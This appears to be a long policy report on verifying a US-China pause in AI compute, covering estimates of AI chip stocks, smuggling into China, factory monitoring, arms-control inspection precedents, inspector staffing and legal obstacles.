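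Customs records show goods crossing borders, but exporting and importing countries often record the same goods differently. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. This is mainly because Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues infer from the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 that many of the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia contain AI chips.

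Gaps of this kind suggest smuggling but don't prove it. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Other shipments are declared as different goods, so they don't appear in the server trade data. In October, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At the prices above, that is only about 30 servers, or 240 chips, so a large smuggling operation could consist of many shipments of that size.

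Another approach, adding up the chips in known data centres, would miss too many of them. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat such figures for China as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems and information about Chinese computing is very limited.

The number of scrapped chips is the least documented term in the estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does not subtract them, on the grounds that most chips are too new for retirements to matter much. That is reasonable for studying industry trends but not for finding hidden chips. If 1% of a country's two million chips failed each year, it would lose 20,000 but could claim to have lost 40,000 and hide the difference, unless inspectors had seen the remains.

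### The latest totals

Using customs and production data, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Those shares of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 come to about 14 million for the United States and two million for China.

The totals have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times the ten million or so of 2025, the world total will be around 45 million by the end of the year.

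| | End of 2025 | End of 2026, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| World | 20 million | 45 million |
| United States | 14 million | 32 million |
| China | 2 million | 3 to 4.5 million |

The upper figure for China in 2026 assumes its share stays at 10%. The lower figure is the 2025 stock plus Huawei's expected 2026 output, so it leaves out new imports and smuggled chips.

These are estimates of sales, with wide margins of error. For a single chip model, the top of Epoch AI's 90% range is usually about twice the bottom, though the errors partly cancel when estimates for many models are added together. The figures also leave out gaming cards and smaller makes of AI chip, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Even 5% of the 2025 total would be a million H100-equivalents.

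The totals also depend on how chips are converted into H100-equivalents. The sales database compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, which makes a Blackwell worth about two and a half H100s. TPP, the American export control measure that the MIRI draft uses, can take a faster 4-bit speed into account. By that measure, a B300, the newer version of Blackwell, is worth about 3.4 H100s on Epoch AI's figures. Negotiators would have to choose one measure before comparing totals.

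### Chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but some buyers have evaded the restrictions. The chips they bought are either missing from Chinese import records or mislabelled in them, so estimates must rely on other evidence. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power.

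The study estimates the same quantity in two ways. One starts from chips diverted from the legal supply chain. Epoch AI listed the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The missing Megaspeed chips add another 111,000 H100-equivalents.

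Epoch AI then reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. For example, it allowed for as few as half of the Supermicro servers getting there. It also increased the total to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of diverted chips. To get a range of totals, it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain number. It estimated that 530,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

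The other method is based on resale within China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sold, which it estimated at about 200 to 12,000 a year, with a higher rate for a few months of 2025. After adding an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers, it arrived at an estimate of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then combined the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities.

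The assumed detection rate matters most, and there is little to base it on. Epoch AI drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators find 25% and 33% of cases. Its main text gives 10% to 80% for chips, but a note gives 10% to 60%. Averaging the two methods also made the final range narrower than either method's range. This would be justified if the methods were independent, but they share some of the same chips and press reports.

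Earlier estimates are similar, but they don't provide fully independent support. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, and called the data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended this to 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its resale method on the CNAS model, so a mistake in CNAS's work would affect all three estimates.

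SemiAnalysis uses different data and gets a higher figure. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that would be 1.1 million H100s, or more in H100-equivalents if many of the chips are Blackwells. The figure also covers most of 2026, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's, but it makes the bottom of Epoch AI's range look unlikely. They also apply the chip balance to the whole world and find more chips leaving factories than arriving in data centres outside China. Much of their data is available only to paying subscribers, so outsiders can't check it.

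### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips and does not publish its output. In 2025 it made two main models, the 910B and the 910C, which has more than twice the computing power. Epoch AI collected these estimates for the year:

| Estimate | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
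| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | not given |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 |

The top two totals, from SemiAnalysis and Bernstein, differ by only 15% in number of chips but by just over 40% in computing power, because SemiAnalysis counts many more of the faster model. Using Epoch AI's conversion, SemiAnalysis's estimate equals about 550,000 H100-equivalents and Bernstein's about 390,000. The 40% gap is fairly close to the 50% that a critic of the chip destruction proposal cited. The Commerce Department's figure is far below the others, and Epoch AI suspects it covers only chips that China made without foreign parts.

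Epoch AI favours SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's estimate falls outside that range, which suggests the range is too narrow.

Foreign parts are the main reason for the confusion. Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of logic wafers and memory in 2024 and 2025. Huawei's 910C chip contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so no one could have worked out how many the company could make from Chinese factory output or legal imports.

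Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. It based the Huawei figure on estimates of how many chips each source of memory could supply. Half of the 1.5 million are a model that probably uses slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so an inspector who tracked only HBM would miss them. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips.

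### A balance for China

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many AI chips China held at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that China made or legally imported about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 accounts for 710,000 of them. The H20, a slow chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, accounts for another 220,000. The number of chips scrapped is an illustrative guess, as are the error margins for the H20, Cambricon, other legal imports and scrapped chips.

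| Term | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1,600,000 |
| Huawei production, 2024–25 | 710,000 | 580,000 to 860,000 |
| Legal H20 imports | 220,000 | 180,000 to 270,000 |
| Cambricon production | 35,000 | 30,000 to 50,000 |
| Other legal imports | 235,000 | 190,000 to 280,000 |
| Failed and scrapped | −50,000 | −100,000 to 0 |
| Expected stock | 1.8 million | 1.4 to 2.8 million |

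The last row assumes that the errors are independent, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. It also assumes that China exported none of its chips.

Suppose China declared only the 1.2 million chips that it had made or imported legally, and inspectors found them all. The gap between the estimate and the declaration would be somewhere between 200,000 and 1.6 million chips. Even the low end is too large to attribute to error, so the United States could say with some confidence that chips were missing. But if China declared 1.8 million, the estimate could be anywhere from 400,000 below the declaration to nearly a million above it, and the United States couldn't distinguish an honest declaration from one that left out several hundred thousand chips.

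A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would be about 0.5 per cent of the Chinese stock, and the range of the stock estimate is nearly 140 times the size of the cluster. Knowing the exact number of smuggled chips would narrow that range for American analysts, but the other terms would still leave an error of about 150,000 either way. A chip balance can therefore reveal a very large omission, but finding a cluster of 10,000 would require searching for the site itself.

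### The same error on the American side

China would face a larger version of this problem. A 1% error would leave 18,000 H100-equivalents uncounted in a Chinese stock of 1.8 million, but 140,000 in an American stock of 14 million. At 5%, the figures are 90,000 and 700,000, and the American figure is nearly 40% of China's stock. China would have good reason to reject a percentage tolerance and ask for a fixed number of chips.

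China would have better documents to work from, because most American chips belong to a few listed companies that have to publish audited accounts, but those accounts do not usually give chip numbers. Epoch AI's initial estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was off by more than its middle estimate for all the chips smuggled into China. American exports are uncertain too. Nanos and colleagues believe the United States is the largest source of chips that traders re-export to China. A chip that left Texas for Shenzhen under a false description would be missing from the American count, and Chinese analysts could not easily tell whether it had been smuggled out or hidden by the US government.

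### Could intelligence agencies get within 5%?

Greenblatt's proposal to destroy chips relied on intelligence agencies estimating each country's total to within 5%. This seems achievable for chips from the main Western supply chains. Epoch AI came within about 7% of Nvidia's disclosed total using public information, and an agency that could see the company's order book should do better.

A 5% margin of error is much too optimistic for China's total at present. It would mean an error of 90,000 H100-equivalents either way, but SemiAnalysis's and Bernstein's estimates of a single year of Huawei's production differ by about 160,000. To reach 5%, the range for smuggled chips would have to shrink to less than a seventh of its present width. Greenblatt expected normal records to exist, but American export controls have given Chinese buyers a reason to hide their purchases since 2022, and the smuggling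 cases show that many did.

Intelligence agencies have intercepted messages, informants and classified satellite images, so their figures could be much better than the public ones, but it is unclear whether they are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* only expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate. Small mistakes can also change an estimate substantially. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its ownership database after failing to subtract Oracle's chips from a general category, an error that had added a million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of the world total.

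An agency may also be unable to show how it reached its estimate without exposing its sources, in which case the other party would see an accusation without the evidence for it. Company records are easier to share, but each government has reasons to doubt records from the other country's companies. Chinese officials are unlikely to regard Nvidia as independent of Washington. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's export control bureau. American officials would have similar doubts about Huawei, which probably could not refuse if Beijing asked it to change its books.

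Records are more convincing when the companies that keep them are in different countries. To conceal 100,000 Blackwells, Nvidia would have to hide 200,000 dies that TSMC made in Taiwan and 800,000 stacks of memory, many of them from South Korea. Suppliers would have to falsify their own accounts to match, and risk prosecution at home. This protection weakens as China replaces foreign parts. If a future Ascend used dies from SMIC and memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, all its production records would be under one government. Outsiders could still compare those records with each other and with the factories' purchases of foreign equipment and materials, but a government determined to deceive them could co-ordinate changes to the records.

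### Monitoring chip factories from the first day

Inspectors at the factories could replace estimates of new production with a count. The best place to count is probably where workers join the logic dies to the memory and test the finished chip, because each chip becomes usable there and can be entered in a shared register. If monitoring then followed each chip to a declared site, as in the MIRI draft, any chip that left the line after the first day and never arrived would show up as missing, whether a smuggler or a government had taken it.

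Without factory monitoring, uncertainty about the number of unaccounted-for chips would grow every month. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 production has a margin of error of about 16% either way. The same margin on the 880,000 H100-equivalents expected in 2026 would add 140,000 to the uncertainty in each direction. A 7% error on Nvidia's 23 million would be 1.6 million a year, so China has at least as much to gain from factory monitoring as the United States.

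The baseline declaration would have to include loose dies and memory as well as finished chips, because stockpiled parts can be made into chips later. SemiAnalysis credits a "die bank" of TSMC dies with keeping Huawei's production going through 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, and that about 510,000 of them depend on memory it stockpiled or smuggled. Inspectors would therefore need access to packaging plants as well as to the factories that make the wafers, and packaging plants are in more places. A government could still hide an unregistered store of parts, but it would need somewhere to assemble them.

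Inspectors would learn much less from factory monitoring about chips made before it began. If the United States thought on the first day of the pause that China had between 1.4 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a perfect count of new production would not by itself narrow that range. Inspectors could narrow the estimate of Huawei chips by comparing old production logs with the output they had since watched, provided the logs were genuine. They would learn almost nothing about smuggled chips, which account for most of the uncertainty, because those were made outside China and changed hands several times before reaching their users. The problem would shrink over several years as old chips wore out, but nearly all of them would still work after a six-month pause.

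## Getting inspectors into data centres under escort

Monitoring factories reveals little about the chips already in use, so inspectors have to visit the data centres that house them. The host has to let foreigners it will suspect of being spies walk through buildings that contain some of its most valuable secrets. Governments have accepted similar visits at missile factories, nuclear plants and private chemical works, and the rules for those visits cover much of what an agreement on data centres would need.

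### Four precedents

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles. The US government's International Information Programs puts the total destroyed at 2,692. Each country could also station up to 30 inspectors at a factory on the other's territory to check that no new missiles of that class came out. The Americans chose a plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals. The Soviet inspectors took up their posts outside the Hercules plant in Utah in June 1988. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, they inspected every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile.

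AI chips are so small that the same rule at a data centre would mean searching every bag. Resident inspectors would be more useful at a chip packaging plant, where finished chips leave in bulk through a few doors, or at a data centre that the host has switched off, where hardly anything needs to leave.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, relied on short visits. Each country could make 18 a year: ten "Type One" inspections at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight "Type Two" inspections of weapons that were not deployed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the number of Russian sites at 35, so the United States could visit each one about once every two years. Every missile and bomber had its own identifier, and counting chips would require something similar. But Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 540 deployed missiles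 and bombers, whereas each party to a compute pause would declare millions of chips.

New START also shows how inspectors can lose access. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections under the treaty, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). They agreed to stop them in March 2020 because of Covid-19. When the United States gave notice of a new inspection in August 2022, Russia "temporarily" exempted all its facilities, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from flying to the United States. The State Department replied that the exemption clause was meant for specific conditions at specific facilities. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

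The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks buildings as well as what is in them. A government gives the agency the design of a nuclear plant, and inspectors compare the drawings with the structure during construction and after alterations. At a data centre, the same check could reveal a hall that isn't on the plan, or a power supply much larger than the declared chips need. But the drawings would go out of date sooner, because operators refit data halls every few years, while reactors keep roughly the same layout for decades.

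Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests adapting another IAEA document, the itemised list of all nuclear material at a site. The data-centre version would list chips, ordinary processors, memory, network hardware and cooling systems, and would go to the inspecting body in confidence. Krawec thinks it would be hard to introduce now because no body has the power to demand it. An agreement on a pause could give the inspecting body that power.

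The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, under which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors into private businesses that make legal products. The convention sorts chemicals into schedules by their danger and their civilian uses. Under the American Code of Federal Regulations (2015), a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals, the middle group, gets 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which may last up to 96 hours. A plant that handles Schedule 3 chemicals, the least dangerous group, gets 120 hours' notice, and the inspection may last up to 24 hours. These inspections are fairly routine. India received 22 in 2023, according to NACWC, its national authority for the convention.

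The Chemical Weapons Convention protects trade secrets through managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and it may ask inspectors to choose a sample of rooms at random instead of entering them all. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. For chemicals, the host can limit the analysis of a sample to whether a banned substance is present, but no comparable test exists for a chip. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, makes the same point about clusters of GPUs, which can train medical models or cyberweapons.

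### One visit, from notice to report

Data centre visits could follow the INF Treaty's inspection protocol (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists), with a few rules borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Suppose China wants to visit a site in Texas where the United States has declared 80,000 chips in about 1,100 racks.

Under the INF protocol, each side first gave the other lists of up to 200 proposed inspectors. The host had 20 days to object to anyone on them and 30 days to provide visas. If it objected, it notified the other side, which removed the name. The host could also have an inspector removed later for breaking the rules. A host could misuse these powers to shrink the other side's pool of inspectors, so a treaty on data centres might limit how many names each party could reject in a year.

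China then announces a date, an airport and the names of ten inspectors, the INF limit for an ordinary visit, but does not yet name the site. INF inspectors making baseline visits named the site between four and 48 hours after they were due to land. The United States may not refuse the visit, but it may postpone it for a reason specific to that building, such as a fire. It must put the reason and a new date in writing. If New START's exemption clause had set the same conditions, Russia could not have used it to close every site to inspectors at once.

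At the airport, American escorts examine the team's equipment in the inspectors' presence. They may reject anything that can perform a function unrelated to the inspection. Under the INF Treaty, hosts impounded rejected items until the team left the country, and approved equipment stayed in tamper-proof containers in a store with two locks, so neither side could access it alone. Both sides should sign a list of the rejected items, so that there is a record if the host blocks a measurement by rejecting the same instrument on every visit.

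Once the inspectors name a site, the host has nine hours to get them there. The escorts choose the route and may refuse any detour. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could guard the exits and search departing vehicles, but only after they arrived. Nine hours is long enough to move some racks, so a pause treaty would also need evidence of what passed through the loading doors before the inspectors arrived, perhaps from sealed cameras.

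The INF protocol allowed one hour for the briefing on arrival. Chemical inspections allow up to three hours, according to guidance from India's NACWC, to describe the plant, its safety rules and its restrictions on access. At a data centre in Texas, the site manager would give the inspectors a plan showing every hall and the number of chips in it. The manager should also say what the host intends to cover or withhold, number those places on the plan and give a reason for each. The inspectors can then raise objections before the inspection starts rather than partway through.

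For the walk-through, the team splits into pairs, each with an escort. The INF protocol let inspectors into any space large enough to contain a missile or its launcher. Here they would have access to any space large enough to contain a server. The host may keep the inspectors out of a small room if they can see from the doorway that it holds no chips. It may leave other equipment covered if it shows that the cover does not hide an undeclared server. INF hosts had to do the same for shrouded objects on some visits, by lifting part of the cover or by measuring or weighing what was under it. If the pair is not satisfied, it writes down the place, the time and what the host offered to show.

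If each of the five pairs spent five minutes on a rack, the team would need about 18 hours to inspect every rack. The INF protocol limited an ordinary visit to 24 hours, with up to eight more if the escort agreed, so the inspectors would have to work through the night. The 96 hours allowed at Schedule 2 chemical plants would suit a large data centre better.

Inspectors ask questions through their escort and may telephone their embassy. The host may decline to answer some questions, such as which customer rents a particular hall. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, when an inspector still had doubts about an object or building, the host photographed it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side received a print. The unanswered question, any explanation and the photograph went into the report.

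The two sides complete the report at the site, within four hours under the INF rules. It records facts such as counts, measurements and refusals, and governments judge compliance. The host may add comments. One person from each side signs, and each side keeps a copy. One covered cabinet may mean very little, but a series of reports could show a pattern, such as the host refusing access to the same room on three visits.

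### What hosts fear, and the remedies

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the underlying problem the transparency–security trade-off, meaning that states believe the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. How much security a state loses depends on which secrets it reveals.

Many people worry first that an inspector could steal a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A trillion weights stored at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket drive. To copy them, an inspector would have to connect something to a machine or leave a device behind, and escorts can watch for both.

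Hardware designs are more exposed, because an experienced engineer could learn a lot from a hall's cabling and cooling, particularly in a hall built around a company's own chips. Customer names may also appear on labels and screens, and cloud companies have usually promised to keep them confidential.

Military work raises a different concern, because even its location within a data centre may be secret. A detailed plan of the transformers and cooling plant would also help a saboteur. This worry is reasonable, since AI Frontiers itself mentions sabotage and cyberattacks as ways to slow a country that refuses inspection. Where possible, a government could move military computing into separate buildings before the visits began, because a few secret racks could otherwise restrict access to a whole commercial site.

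Covers work well for protecting designs and labels, as long as inspectors can still confirm how many chips are underneath. Instruments are harder to agree on, because one the inspectors bring might contain a hidden recorder and one the host supplies might give false readings. A common solution in arms control is for inspectors to bring several identical copies. The host picks one at random to take apart, and the inspectors use another. Tape measures, scales and instant cameras are simple enough to need little of this checking.

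An agreed route keeps inspectors out of rooms they have no reason to enter, but a host could draw it to avoid a hall full of undeclared chips. Inspectors should therefore have a plan of the whole building and, after they arrive, choose some of the aisles to inspect.

Barring inspectors from the network protects weights and customer data better than covering the equipment does. Inspectors can still count chips or confirm that a hall has no power, but they can't tell what the working chips are doing. Escorted visits are therefore well suited to a shutdown or a freeze on installed chips, but they can't by themselves enforce a ban on training that still allows inference.

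### Whole-lab inspection

The August 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers proposes nearly the opposite. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and data on how the company uses its computing power. They could also question employees, watch them work, and use AI agents to search the records for possible violations. Companies already collect most of this information, so inspectors would mainly need permission to read it.

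Inspectors with access to a data centre's computing jobs could check whether a company was following rules about research, which they could not do on an escorted visit or by counting chips. They could look at the jobs using the most computing and ask what each was for, or check whether the company was letting AI systems carry out AI research on their own.

Few companies would willingly show a foreign government this much. AI Frontiers argues that they would lose little, because states can already steal the same secrets. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign state could bribe or coerce insiders, exploit software flaws, or plant spyware in hardware on its way to the company.

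There is evidence that such theft happens. In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets, alleging that Ding had copied more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. But the alleged copying took about a year, covered part of one company's work and ended in an indictment. Whole-lab inspection would give a rival government a continuous supply of information from every leading company, without risk. AI Frontiers shows that theft is possible, but gives no evidence that states already obtain anything close to that.

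Inspectors with read-only access can't change a system, but they can still remember any secrets they read. American companies would reveal more than Chinese ones, because American companies are ahead and Chinese developers already publish the weights of many of their best models.

The argument is stronger for training methods than for model weights. During a pause, a country that learned a better training method would need a forbidden training run to benefit from it, and that run could be detected. Stolen weights are useful immediately. AI Frontiers does not include weights among the things inspectors would read, and a treaty should exclude them explicitly. Training methods would still be valuable after the pause, so companies would want the pause to last long enough for those methods to become outdated.

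Another difficulty is that the host controls the systems that produce the logs, so a company with its government's help could keep a project out of them. Interviews and the inspectors' permanent presence would make such a project hard to hide among hundreds of employees who know each other's work, but not if it were a military project with its own staff and building. AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would still have to track chips to look for hidden projects.

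A more limited version might be acceptable sooner. Inspectors could read only the records of which jobs ran on which chips, using the company's computers in a room from which they could not take copies. Others want to replace much of the reading with technology. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong notes that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, treats oversight, proofs and monitoring of infrastructure as complementary, and adds that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing.

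### Who should inspect

Bilateral arms control treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 agreements. Under the INF protocol, inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them. Each government trusts its own people to report what they see, and can train them without first setting up an international organisation. However, the host will assume that some of the inspectors are spies.

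International inspectors are much more common in treaties with many members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty, partly because a government would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. Hosts would still have some control over who came. Under the chemical convention, each state has 30 days to accept or reject every proposed inspector, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*. According to the same site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, only specially designated inspectors may carry out challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that one member demands because it suspects another of violating the convention.

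National inspectors are the practical choice for a pause of a few months between two countries, because a new organisation would barely have time to hire its staff before the pause ended. A joint body makes more sense in third countries, where an American and a Chinese inspector could count the same chips together with the host government's consent. The INF Treaty offers a precedent for requiring that consent. It had only two parties, but *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that inspections at missile bases in other countries also needed those countries' consent.

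### The law in each country

American data centres are mostly private property, and the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. If an owner objects to an inspection, officials generally need a warrant. For chemical plants, Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets officials apply for an administrative warrant when an owner refuses a routine visit. The president could probably arrange visits to willing companies without a new law, but compelling unwilling companies would require a law similar to the 1998 one.

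The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has relevant experience because it leads, hosts and escorts international inspections of private chemical plants under federal regulations (*15 C.F.R. Part 716*). The bureau also enforces the export controls on AI chips, which create another obstacle. US rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even within the United States. Chinese inspectors would need an exemption or a licence before looking inside a server.

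In China, the government could order most companies to admit inspectors, but the law limits what employees may say and show. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers a wide range of information, and a 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law to documents and data that bear on national security. The 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An engineer might fear prosecution for answering an inspector's question honestly, so Beijing would have to approve the permitted answers and records in advance. China already admits OPCW inspectors to its chemical plants, so these laws don't rule out inspections.

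Beijing would also have to decide which agency was in charge of inspections. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight government bodies with an interest in AI safety talks, including the internet regulator, the planning commission, the security ministries and the army. None has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. If one of them promised access to a building that another controlled, the inspectors could be kept out.

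Other countries' chemical weapons laws could serve as models for both. Australia's statute (Australian Government, 2014) covers warrants, announcing entry, agreements with individual facilities and managed access. It also covers compensation for damage to electronic equipment, which data-centre owners would ask about. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 gave officials their powers. DESNZ (2016), the British energy department, says the convention took effect there after intensive consultations with the chemical industry.

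### How many inspectors?

Neither government has published a list of its large AI sites, so any staffing estimate has to assume how many there are. The extrapolated stocks are 32 million H100-equivalents in the United States and about four million in China. If the average large site holds 200,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 50,000 in China, there are 160 American sites and about 80 Chinese ones.

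Assume that a full visit takes ten inspectors six days: four at the site, and two for travel, entry checks and the report. That comes to 60 inspector-days. A short return visit, in which four people check a sample of racks over three days, takes 12. If each inspector can spend 150 days a year on visits, the requirements are:

| Visits to each site | Chinese inspectors in the US | American inspectors in China |
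|---|---|---|
| New START's rate, about one full visit every two years | 82 visits a year, 4,920 inspector-days, 33 people | 41 visits a year, 2,460 inspector-days, 17 people |
| One full and three short visits a year | 640 visits a year, 15,360 inspector-days, 103 people | 320 visits a year, 7,680 inspector-days, 52 people |
| Four full visits a year | 640 visits a year, 38,400 inspector-days, 256 people | 320 visits a year, 19,200 inspector-days, 128 people |

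New START's inspection rate is too low for a short pause. At that rate, Chinese inspectors would make 41 visits in six months and miss about three-quarters of the American sites. Four full visits a year would require more than 200 Chinese inspectors, the limit for an inspector list under the INF Treaty. The middle schedule is more practical. It would need 155 inspectors across both sides, about 50% more than the roughly 100 that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for the OPCW. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility, so four visits would not be far out of line with existing practice.

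The first round is the bottleneck, because every site needs a full visit before anyone can confirm the baseline declaration. The INF protocol allowed up to ten baseline inspections at once. At that rate, Chinese inspectors would take 96 days to visit all the American sites, more than half of a six-month pause, and American inspectors would take 48 days to visit the Chinese sites. Covering the American sites in 30 days would take 32 teams, or 320 inspectors, and the United States would need escorts and interpreters for all of them.

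Permanent inspectors would be practical at only a few sites. Keeping even two on duty around the clock at each American site, in three shifts, would require 960 Chinese inspectors, without allowing for days off.

Governments can afford data-centre technicians to count chips and check power supplies, but inspecting a whole lab requires people who can follow frontier research. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Governments could borrow staff from their own AI companies, but the host would then have to show its code to people who would later return to a competitor.

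### What could start within weeks

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It entered into force in June 1988, and the first baseline inspections followed in July. In the meantime, the United States set up an inspection agency and rehearsed with mock inspections. On that timetable, a six-month compute pause that began at signing would have ended before the first inspector arrived.

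A smaller operation could start sooner. The INF protocol allowed 20 days for objections to inspectors and 30 days for issuing visas. With the same deadlines, the first teams could travel about a month after the governments exchanged lists of inspectors. They could begin with the largest sites, if the owners consented and had switched the equipment off, because checking a shutdown takes few instruments and exposes few secrets.

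Visiting every large site would take several months, even if both governments recruited quickly. During that time, they would also have to agree on access rules for individual sites and pass any laws needed to deal with owners who refused entry. This would take up most of the 120-day registration period that Scher and colleagues propose.

More ambitious arrangements would take years. The Asia Society expects the two countries to need one to two years to build even some elements of a lasting system for co-operation on AI safety, such as technical channels between expert bodies. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about what data centres compute could not be verified today, but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort.

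The two countries could avoid much of the early delay by preparing now, which neither needs the other's permission to do. Each could train escorts, draft the legal exemptions and hold mock inspections at its own data centres. These inspections would show how long a team needs for each rack and what a visitor can learn from the parts of a hall that the host forgot to cover.

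## Counting the chips and keeping the count valid

Ten inspectors with four days at a large site can't examine every chip. Suppose the host has declared 100,800 chips in 1,400 racks of 72. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell racks, each rack draws about 120 kilowatts and has 18 drawers, called compute trays, with four chips per tray.

Such a declaration can be false in two ways, each needing a different check. The host may have put dummies in some of the declared slots, so that the count is right while the real chips are running somewhere else. Inspectors can find these by opening a random sample of racks. Or the host may have extra chips in an undeclared room. Inspectors could open all 1,400 declared racks without finding any of those, so they have to search the whole building.

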